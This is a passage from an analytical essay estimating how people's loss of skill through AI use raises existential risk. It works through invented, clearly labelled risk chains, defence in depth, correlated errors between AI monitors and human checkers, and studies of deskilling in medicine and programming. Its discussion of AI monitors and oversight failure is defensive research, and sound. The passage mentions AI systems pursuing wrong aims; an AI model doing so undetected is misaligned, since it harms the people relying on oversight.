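The structure of these methods carries over to deskilling fairly well. An estimator can separate noticing a failure from repairing it, as SPAR-H separates diagnosis from action. The estimator can also scale a multiplier by how much skill people have lost, much as HEART scales its multipliers. The THERP tables suggest that lost skill may matter most under stress. If so, studies of routine work with AI could underestimate how much deskilling affects people's handling of emergencies, which matter far more to existential risk than routine work does.

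The values carry over much less well. SPAR-H applies a multiplier to a normal error rate, which engineers have for tasks such as operating a switch. Nobody has a comparable rate for noticing that an AI system has begun to pursue the wrong aims, so the rate multiplied would be a guess, and so would the result, even if the factor of 10 came from good data.

Reliability methods also tend to assume that institutions work. A later NRC method assumes control-room crews who have trained together within fixed teams and work processes. In a deskilled society, those crews might no longer exist. Bell and Holroyd note that critics fault early methods, including HEART and THERP, for neglecting context and the influence of organisations. A more recent NRC method goes further by including 20 factors that affect performance and treating coordination between teams separately, but it still models how people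 carry out particular tasks.

The largest gap is between one person's error rate and a society's chance of failing to stop a disaster. Suppose three people check the same AI system independently, and disaster follows only if all three miss a fault. At SPAR-H's normal rate for diagnosis, each misses it 1% of the time, so all three miss it one time in a million. If deskilling raises each person's rate tenfold, to 10%, all three miss it one time in a thousand, which is a thousandfold increase.

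But the three checkers would probably not be independent. If they had all learned the job from the same AI system, they might share its blind spots. In the extreme case where they always miss the same faults, the chance that all three fail rises from 1% to 10%, a multiplier of 10. This group is more dangerous than one with independent checkers, even though its multiplier is a hundred times smaller. Comparing multipliers without their baselines would therefore lead to the wrong priorities.

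Looking only at the multiplier can also hide the benefit of a backup. Suppose an AI monitor catches 90% of the faults that people miss, whether or not those people are skilled. The risk falls by 90% both with and without deskilling, so deskilling's contribution also falls by 90%, but the multiplier stays the same.

For these reasons, an estimator should not insert SPAR-H's multiplier of 10 or HEART's multiplier of 17 directly into a calculation of total AI risk. Either could serve as a rough input for one person's performance on one step, but the estimator would still need to model the other people, the backups and the failures that no human could stop.

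### Why the largest risks dominate

Arden Koehler made a related point about climate change when she, Wiblin and a colleague interviewed Toby Ord. She suggested that a risk factor may matter most through its effect on the larger risks, and Ord agreed. His figures show why. He puts the chance that a natural pandemic causes extinction this century at about 1 in 10,000. If, as he supposed for the sake of argument, there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change and it would make such a pandemic ten times as dangerous, that adds only about 0.005 percentage points to existential risk.

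Ord also thought that a more ordinary amount of climate change might strain governments enough to raise the biggest risks by a tenth. He puts existential risk this century at 10% from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If those figures already include the strain, the multiplier of 1.1 accounts for about 1.2 percentage points of the two risks combined, which matches the invented contribution of deskilling only by coincidence. The modest multiplier on large risks adds well over 200 times as much as the tenfold multiplier on a small one. That contribution is slightly above the range Ord gave for climate change as a risk factor, so the tenth is better treated as an illustration than as his settled view.

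How much deskilling adds to total risk also depends on how likely it is. Ord is wary of scenarios that require two rare disasters at once, since two independent events with a 1 in 100 chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding. This objection may apply less to deskilling, which could be common, gradual and already present when an AI system fails. A moderate and likely loss of skill could therefore add more to total risk than a total loss that almost certainly won't happen.

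An estimator should therefore start with the largest parts of total AI risk and ask whether human skill affects them. To use invented numbers again, doubling a 0.1% risk adds 0.1 percentage points, while raising a 5% risk by a tenth adds 0.5. Estimators could easily spend most of their effort on the small risk, because the effect of lost skill is more obvious there and the studies may be better. But if human skill doesn't affect the large risk, deskilling adds nothing to it, however large it is.

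Some steps affect nearly every route to catastrophe, so even a small multiplier on one of them can change the total risk considerably. Ord gets his 10% estimate for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Suppose the 20% would be 17.6%, an invented figure, if people kept their skills. The total would then be 8.8% instead of 10%. Howes similarly observes that halving the probability of any one step in a chain of events leading to extinction halves the probability of the whole chain. A multiplier applies in full to the total when every catastrophe must pass through the step it changes, but affects only part of the total when that step belongs to one of several separate routes.

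In a multiplier model, the shares of different risk factors can add up to more than 100%. If three factors each doubled total AI risk, together they would multiply it by eight. Removing any one of them would halve the risk, so each would have a share of 50% and the three shares would add up to 150%. Removing all three would eliminate 87.5% of the risk. As Ord says, eliminating one factor leaves less for eliminating another to achieve. The invented 12% for deskilling is therefore the reduction from removing deskilling alone. A government that had already ended the race between AI developers might gain fewer percentage points from preserving people's skills.

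## Failures that go uncaught or unrecovered

In the invented example, deskilling doubles the risk from AI failures that skilled people could have stopped, from 1.2% to 2.4%. It is hard to judge whether a bare multiplier of 2 is plausible. It becomes easier if the estimator breaks the risk into steps. An AI system fails badly, nobody notices and stops the failure before it does large-scale harm, and nobody ever repairs the harm. The risk is then

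risk = s × u × r,

where s is the chance of a serious AI failure during the period, u is the chance that such a failure goes uncaught, and r is the chance that an uncaught failure is then unrecovered.

| Step | Skills kept (invented) | With deskilling (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A serious AI failure happens (s) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| It goes uncaught (u) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| It is then unrecovered (r) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
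| All three | 1.2% | 2.4% |

A failure is "serious" here if practised people could have caught or repaired it, and if its harm would amount to an existential catastrophe were it permanent. Most AI failures fall far short of that. The chain excludes catastrophes that no human skill could have prevented, but these still count towards total AI risk, so the chain accounts for a smaller share of that total.

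The first probability is the same in both columns because the baseline world has the same AI systems with the same faults. An estimator could relax this assumption, since engineers who can no longer read code well may also build worse systems. If that raised the first probability from the invented 0.20 to 0.22, the risk with deskilling would be 2.64%, and deskilling would contribute about 1.4 percentage points instead of 1.2.

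The chain also allows for only one serious failure. If several are likely, s should be the expected number of failures, which can exceed 1. The formula is then a good approximation only while its result is small. Ten serious failures, each with the invented 12% chance of going uncaught and unrecovered, would make a catastrophe more likely than not.

### How much each stage adds

If deskilling affected only catching, the invented risk would be 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.6%, which is 0.4 points above the baseline. If it affected only recovery, the risk would be 0.20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8%, or 0.6 points above. These increases add up to 1.0 points, but the increase when deskilling affects both stages is 1.2 points. The other 0.2 points come from the interaction between the stages, that is, from failures that get through only because the checkers have lost skill and do lasting harm only because the repairers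 have too.

The interaction matters when deciding which retraining to fund. If a government in the deskilled world retrained only the people who check AI systems, the risk, using the same invented numbers, would fall from 2.4% to 1.8%. That is a gain of 0.6 percentage points, although poorer catching alone had added only 0.4. Retraining only the repairers would gain 0.8 points. The two gains add up to 1.4 points, more than the total deskilling added, because both gains include the interaction.

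In this example, recovery matters more than catching even though both probabilities rise by 0.1, because the one for recovery rises by half, from 0.2 to 0.3, while the one for catching rises by only a third, from 0.3 to 0.4.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use a similar chain for extinction risks of every kind. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. If c, g and e are the chances that a danger gets past each layer in turn, the chance of extinction is

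p = c × g × e.

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves p, as Howes observed of any such chain. Equal absolute cuts can lower p by different amounts. Cutting c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, so the benefit depends on how weak the other two layers are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that people choosing between layers should ask which probability they can halve the most times. They expect the cheap improvements in any one layer to run out, so a large enough budget should be split among all three.

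Their layers don't exactly match the steps of the deskilling chain. In their terms, catching an AI failure before it does any damage is prevention, and catching it while the damage is still small is response. They also write only about extinction, whereas an unrecovered failure may leave people alive in a permanently ruined or powerless society. The rule about proportions still applies because it follows from multiplication.

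By this rule, deskilling can do the most harm at the stages where skilled people do best, so an estimator who looks only for stages where people already perform badly will tend to miss the largest effects. To use invented numbers again, if a failure spreads so fast that even practised operators would miss it 95% of the time, deskilling can raise the risk by about a twentieth at most. If practised operators would miss only 1% of failures and deskilled ones miss 4%, the risk quadruples, although the probability of a miss rises by just 3 percentage points.

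If an AI failure killed everyone, r would be 1 with or without human skill, so deskilling could matter only through catching. A large asteroid is the opposite case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that response to one is nearly hopeless and that effort should go to prevention and resilience. Slower failures leave more room for skill at both stages. When harm grows exponentially, as in an epidemic, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an early response can be much more effective than a late one. They also expected automation to create larger systems with no human in the loop, and perhaps more ways for damage to spread by itself.

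### One loss that weakens both stages

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. The idea began in military strategy, according to the EA Forum's *Defense in depth*, and is now standard advice for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for example, suggests several independent and overlapping layers. People often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up.

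As with the three human checkers described earlier, how much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they fail in exactly the same conditions. In the second case, a single technique that failed 1% of the time would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

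Deskilling may be what engineers call a common cause, a single condition that weakens several safeguards at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors who lose practice lose knowledge they need both to recognise a bad result and to take over when automation fails. Mitchell and colleagues trace the point to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to handle a machine's failures as the machine becomes more capable.

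Catching failures and repairing the damage take partly different skills, but even the skills they don't share can disappear together, for instance when a company closes the one department that taught both. The estimate depends on whether failures are poorly caught in the same futures where recovery is poor.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society can lose its ability to coordinate. It may keep its equipment and experts but be unable to get them to the right place, because communications are down or nobody has clear authority. They advise examining what protective arrangements depend on instead of counting the arrangements.

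Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled interactions between layers, but they do discuss risk factors that weaken many defences at once. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra traffic to this one, and the congestion prevented the use of separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

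Multiplying average probabilities misses this effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two equally likely worlds, one in which people keep their skills and one in which they lose them. A serious failure has a 0.20 chance in both.

| World | Goes uncaught (invented) | Then unrecovered (invented) | Risk (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| Unskilled | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.0% |
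| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.6% |

An estimator who had only the two averages would calculate 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 2.4%. The true figure is 2.6%, because bad catching and bad recovery come in the same world. The gap grows as the worlds move further apart. If skilled people failed 5% of the time at each stage, and unskilled people failed 75% of the time at catching and 55% at recovery, the averages would still be 0.4 and 0.3, but the risk would be about 4.2%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

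Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for two stages of software work, writing code and checking it. It follows a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee. In the terms used here,

average of (u × r) = average u × average r + covariance of u and r.

The covariance is positive when the two tend to be high together. In the first two-world example, both stages are 0.1 above their averages in one world and 0.1 below in the other, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Multiplying this by the 0.20 gives the missing 0.2 percentage points. The covariance can also be negative. For example, a country that knew its people could no longer spot AI failures might spend heavily on emergency drills, and multiplying the averages would then overstate the risk.

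Defining r as the chance of failed recovery among failures that have already gone uncaught avoids the error and makes the chain exact. In the two-world example, five of every eight uncaught failures happen in the unskilled world, so the right value is 0.325 instead of 0.3, and 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.325 gives 2.6%. The main invented example defines its 0.3 in this way, so its 2.4% needs no correction. This would be harder with real data, because data on recovery will mostly come from drills and accidents in places that were prepared well enough to keep records, and fewer failures probably go uncaught there.

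### Could AI monitors replace human ones?

AI systems can also monitor other AI systems, and they don't lose skills through disuse. Language models already routinely check one another's output. If they do this well enough, people's loss of the skill may not matter much.

How much deskilling adds to the risk depends on which failures the AI monitor misses. The table adds a monitor to the invented chain as a second check on failures that people let through. Both worlds have the monitor because they have the same AI.

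| AI monitor | Share of those failures it also misses (invented) | Risk, skills kept (invented) | Risk with deskilling (invented) | Contribution (invented) | Multiplier (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.2 points | 2 |
| Fails independently | 10% | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.12 points | 2 |
| Shares most failures with the AI it watches | 80% | 0.96% | 1.92% | 0.96 points | 2 |
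| Shares blind spots with people who learned from AI | 10% with skills kept, 50% with deskilling | 0.12% | 1.2% | 1.08 points | 10 |

Like the backup described under multiplier models, the independent monitor cuts deskilling's contribution by nine tenths but leaves the multiplier at 2. This is the strongest reason to think that deskilling might add little to total AI risk. A monitor that tends to fail along with the system it watches cuts the contribution by only a fifth.

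In the last row, the AI monitor halves the invented risk in the deskilled world, from 2.4% to 1.2%, but deskilling adds almost as much risk as it does without the monitor, because the monitor would be far more useful alongside skilled people. People who learned their work from an AI system may make the same mistakes as that system, so a similar monitor will miss many of the failures they miss. It will catch more of the failures missed by skilled people who learned some other way, because they make different mistakes.

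Evidence on how often AI systems fail together is growing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same statements and counted how often both accepted a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model is wrong 10% of the time and another 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when the first model shares all of the second's errors. How often both fail can therefore differ tenfold even when each model's accuracy is known.

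Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models to see whether pairs from different families accept fewer of the same false statements. With one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, and much of the difference came from how accurate the models were. The task was simple, and they think errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

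*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. The models in that study are now old, so this worrying trend may have changed since.

Redundancy can still help when failures are partly shared. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people separately wrote 27 versions of the same missile-defence program, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. The new study used AI coding agents instead and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, against about 115 expected if the failures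 had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

A monitor that did as well as that vote would cut the invented figure for deskilling's contribution from 1.2 points to about 0.4. The reduction would be much larger if failures were independent. It is unclear whether the result transfers to AI oversight, where there may be no written specification of what counts as a failure.

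### What people still add to a check

A less accurate checker can be more useful than a more accurate one if it fails on different cases. Dung and Mai make this argument about safety techniques, and it may also apply to people. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison by Zöller and colleagues of doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases. The doctors' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. Human skill could therefore remain valuable even after AI becomes more accurate on average. This advantage is not guaranteed, because some cases are hard for both people and AI. For example, tumours that radiologists find difficult to see on a mammogram also tend to be difficult for AI.

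This independence is easy to lose when one party sees the other's answer first. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first. Ghanem likewise argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

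Checks can also be independent without relying on people. Ghanem notes that conventional program analysers and formal proofs don't share a learned model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. If such tools covered most serious failures, the case for keeping human checkers would be much weaker. These tools are least likely to help where nobody has specified precisely what the system should do.

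Someone also has to check whether the monitors fail independently. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals test this on their own cases, and give a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases as an example. The doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71%. In the audit, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected under independence and the audit is large enough to be sure. But at these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Serious AI failures are much rarer than wrong diagnoses, so testing directly for independence may not be feasible for them.

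Such an audit also needs correct answers to compare with, and in many fields those come from skilled people. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this need by asking two models about a statement and its opposite. If both models accept both, they must share a mistake. This gives a minimum for shared error without anyone knowing the right answers, but the method misses errors where both models are wrong but consistent. A society that had lost its experts could therefore have good AI monitors and struggle to confirm that they were good.

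AI might replace people in recovering from failures as well as in catching them, but the dependence is more direct in recovery. If the response to a failure is to shut down a widely used model, every repair tool built on that model stops too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the everyday example of not storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation with no other way to keep an essential service running may hesitate to turn a system off. Lost recovery skills can therefore make catching failures less effective, because people who notice a failure may decide they can't manage without the system and leave it running.

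### Catastrophes and permanent loss without one

The chain covers only part of the formula from Sienicki and Sienicki given near the start,

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C),

where E is any of the three existential endpoints, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding E after C. An uncaught failure in the chain is one way for C to happen. With the invented numbers, deskilling raises the chance of a catastrophe of this kind from 6% to 8%, and lowers the chance of avoiding permanent loss after it from 80% to 70%.

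Because the formula follows from the rules of probability, it holds even if catastrophe and recovery are not independent, but it can't show that a catastrophe caused the permanent loss that came with it. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against calculating Q by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, since these outcomes may share causes. A society that rebuilt its power stations but could never again overrule the software that ran them would have avoided collapse but still reached another endpoint, disempowerment.

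The last term is permanent loss without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe similar "capability risks", which permanently remove an ability that society needs and may take centuries to lead to extinction. One of their examples is a social structure that can no longer adapt to new circumstances, and enfeeblement could be another. The three-step chain leaves out such losses, so the running example assumes that deskilling does not change the last term. If deskilling raised it by 0.5 percentage points, the contribution would be 1.7 points instead of 1.2. These figures are invented.

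Q can also be a misleading measure of progress. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a policy may mostly prevent catastrophes that people would have recovered from anyway. The remaining catastrophes then look less recoverable, even though total risk has fallen.

To see how, suppose the invented 8% chance of an uncaught failure consists of a 6% chance of a milder one, which is unrecovered 15% of the time, and a 2% chance of a severe one, which is unrecovered 75% of the time. The total risk is 0.9% + 1.5% = 2.4%, and 30% of uncaught failures are unrecovered. Retrained checkers now catch half of the milder failures. The risk falls to 1.95%, but the unrecovered share rises to 39%. Someone who watched only that share would conclude that the training had made things worse. (These numbers are invented as well.)

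Deskilling could produce the opposite illusion, in which society seems to recover better from AI failures while the risk rises. In another invented case, the baseline chance of an uncaught failure is 6%, and society fails to recover from 20% of such failures, so the risk is 1.2%. Suppose people who have lost some skill then start to miss many minor failures they would once have caught. This adds another 6% chance of an uncaught failure, but society repairs nine in ten of these minor ones. The unrecovered share falls to 15%, while the risk rises to 1.8%. A good record of recovering from AI failures is therefore weak evidence that deskilling is harmless, unless the number of missed failures has stayed the same.

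## What studies of skill loss say about the inputs

The chance that people miss an AI failure is the invented number in the running example that research comes closest to measuring. Most studies of skill loss, though, measure how well people do a task once the AI is gone. That matters if an organisation has to switch a system off and carry on by hand. To catch a failure, people have to notice a plausible wrong answer while the AI is still running. Fewer studies test this directly, but an estimator should give them more weight.

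### Doctors who work without AI after using it

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from four Polish colonoscopy clinics that introduced an AI system to flag suspicious growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done with the system off in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

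The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It is less clear that AI caused it. Poland suspended its national screening programme halfway through the study, and the clinics took so many patients from their waiting lists that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched faster, but the study has no data on how long they looked. The two clinics with the best detection rates at the start also fell furthest, and they could simply have been returning to their normal level after an unusually good spell.

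The detection rate with the AI on raises the same doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials' control groups had already lost some skill. It could also mean that something other than skill loss lowered detection, whether or not the AI was on.

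Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without the AI. A lapse of attention is probably easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. The number of advanced adenomas the doctors found per examination did not change.

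A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian clinics had removed it, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI.

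This null result doesn't rule out skill loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Their result is also compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, which overlaps with the Polish range. The count also left out polyps below 5 mm, so it could have missed a loss that affects mainly small growths. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it, although the study used existing records and included only six doctors.

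These results don't convert neatly into a miss rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. Two invented figures show how much this matters. If 40% of the Polish patients had one, the doctors' miss rate rose from 29% to 44%, a ratio of 1.5. If 60% had one, it rose from 53% to 63%, a ratio of 1.2.

### Learning with AI at hand

Experiments on learning give clearer answers about cause because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two short tasks that required a code library none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the chatbot group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The chatbot group wasn't significantly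 faster at the tasks.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI did better there because they ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the overall scores.

How people used the chatbot seems to matter as well. Four developers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the code averaged 86%. But the participants chose these approaches themselves, and the groups are far too small to show that asking questions caused the higher scores.

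This is never-skilling, observed over about an hour. It doesn't show that anyone lost a skill they already had. In the first two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people in the no-AI group used AI anyway, so future researchers may have trouble finding comparison groups that work without it.

In a larger experiment, described by Tsipursky (2026) in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two designs of AI assistant with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than a control group without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that none of them could use AI for. Others practised with a guided tutor that pushed them to work through each problem. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and their exam scores did not differ significantly from the control group's. The amount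 of deskilling to expect therefore depends partly on which products people use.

AI can also leave people more capable. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it kept some of their gains. Support agents immediately see how a customer reacts to a reply. This may teach them more than students learn from copying a solution, but neither study tested that explanation.

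In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with optional AI help, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help cost less. People who find puzzles hard are presumably quicker to ask, so the help may not explain the whole gap. The first round partly checks for this because it shows how well people did before they could get help.

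Finished work doesn't show these differences. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that two programmers can produce the same output with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants of two competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results fit the idea that the qualifying rounds let in people who use AI alongside practice and keep out those who use it instead of practice. An estimator could use supervised tests of this kind, but not productivity figures, to measure how common deskilling is.

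### Noticing when AI is wrong

Experienced people tend to catch more AI errors than beginners do, but they still miss many. The sharpest contrast comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%.

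Without a false suggestion, all three groups got about 80% right. A hospital comparing them on ordinary cases would therefore have found almost no difference, even though the best group was more than twice as good as the worst at resisting false suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues made the suggestions wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, and nobody's health depended on the readings, so the percentages themselves may not apply to real screening.

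*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 259 Swedish doctors and medical students. The participants diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums on their own and then again with made-up AI suggestions, three of which were wrong. On the three photographs with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. It fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years' experience and from 35% to 17% among students. Participants first gave 322 correct answers on these photographs, then changed 174 of them (54%) to wrong ones after seeing the suggestions.

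Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the photographs where the AI was right. Most users would therefore have good reason to trust such a system, which makes its occasional errors harder to catch.

An AI system can also fail by not flagging a problem. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had missed. They typically found 71% of these cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the AI's prompts on screen. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, reports a similar pattern. Experts caught 51% of the planted errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those in which it left something out. They also objected to 10% of its correct outputs. These results are a bad sign for human oversight if the most important AI failures trigger no warning.

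People don't seem to know when an AI system is misleading them. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy.

People can also notice a problem and still make the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists changed the patient's treatment plan to fit a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the breast scan cases they had categorised correctly. An estimate of uncaught failures based only on what people notice will therefore be too low.

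Lack of skill explains only part of this. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI. In another trial, 44 doctors completed 20 hours of training about AI, but those who then received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. Because every doctor took the training, the trial can't show whether it helped a little. But the results suggest that some deference to AI would remain in a society that kept all its skills.

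### Turning one study into a ratio of miss rates

The eardrum study is the most convenient one to convert, because it gives each group's accuracy on the photographs where the AI was wrong. Let a miss be a wrong final diagnosis after a wrong suggestion. Doctors with five years' experience or less were right 24% of the time, so they missed 76%. Doctors with at least 11 years were right 36% of the time, so they missed 64%. Then

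miss-rate ratio = 0.76 / 0.64 ≈ 1.19.

The less experienced doctors missed about a fifth more. This ratio is small partly because the experienced doctors missed so much themselves. Starting from 64%, no group could have a ratio above 1.56. The odds ratio, which doesn't have this ceiling, is

(0.76 / 0.24) / (0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 1.8.

The table adds two other comparisons, all for cases where the AI was wrong.

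| Comparison | Misses, less experienced | Misses, most experienced | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues, up to 5 years against 11 or more | 76% | 64% | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| Hedman and colleagues, students against 11 years or more | 83% | 64% | 1.30 | 2.7 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez, inexperienced against very experienced | 80% | 55% | 1.47 | 3.4 |

The running example uses an invented figure of 30% for the share of serious failures that practised people miss. Multiplying that share by 1.19 gives 36%, and multiplying its odds by 1.8 gives about 43%. The example's figure with deskilling, 40%, is also invented, so it falls between these two results only by coincidence.

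Using the ratio this way requires several assumptions, some of them weak. One is that a new doctor resembles a doctor who has lost skill. A doctor who trained with AI from the start might do worse than today's beginners, and one whose skill has only faded might do better. Older doctors may differ from new ones in other ways, such as how readily they trust new software.

The calculation also assumes that every wrong final diagnosis means the doctor failed to catch the AI's error. There were three possible diagnoses, so a doctor could reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick the other wrong one. Counting such cases as misses makes both rates too high.

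The estimate uses only three photographs to represent all AI errors. If we treat every answer as independent, the ratio of 1.19 could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.4 given chance alone. The true range is probably wider because every doctor judged the same three photographs, so the answers aren't fully independent.

Test conditions also have to resemble conditions at work. Participants had 30 seconds per photograph and no patient in front of them. They had also just diagnosed the same photographs alone, so they had their own opinion to compare with the AI's. Real users often see the AI's answer first and may do worse.

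The last and largest assumption is that a ratio for eardrums also holds for serious AI failures. I trust the direction of the effect much more than its size.

Deskilling's contribution includes only the gap between more and less skilled people who both have the AI. In the same study, the most experienced doctors' miss rate rose from 44% to 64%, a ratio of 1.45, when they saw the wrong suggestions. Using this larger ratio would overstate the contribution. People in the baseline world use the same AI and see the same wrong suggestions, so this harm occurs with or without deskilling.

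### Code review, enrolment and a false police tip

Programming offers some evidence on whether checking keeps up when AI produces more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

This is evidence against the idea that review collapses as soon as AI writes the code, but weaker evidence that review works as well as before. With twice as many changes, the same share means twice as many reverts. A firm also reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so if reviewers and users became worse at noticing, the share could stay flat while undetected faults accumulated. And most of these developers presumably learned to program before AI could do it for them, in which case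 the study provides little evidence about how the next generation will review code.

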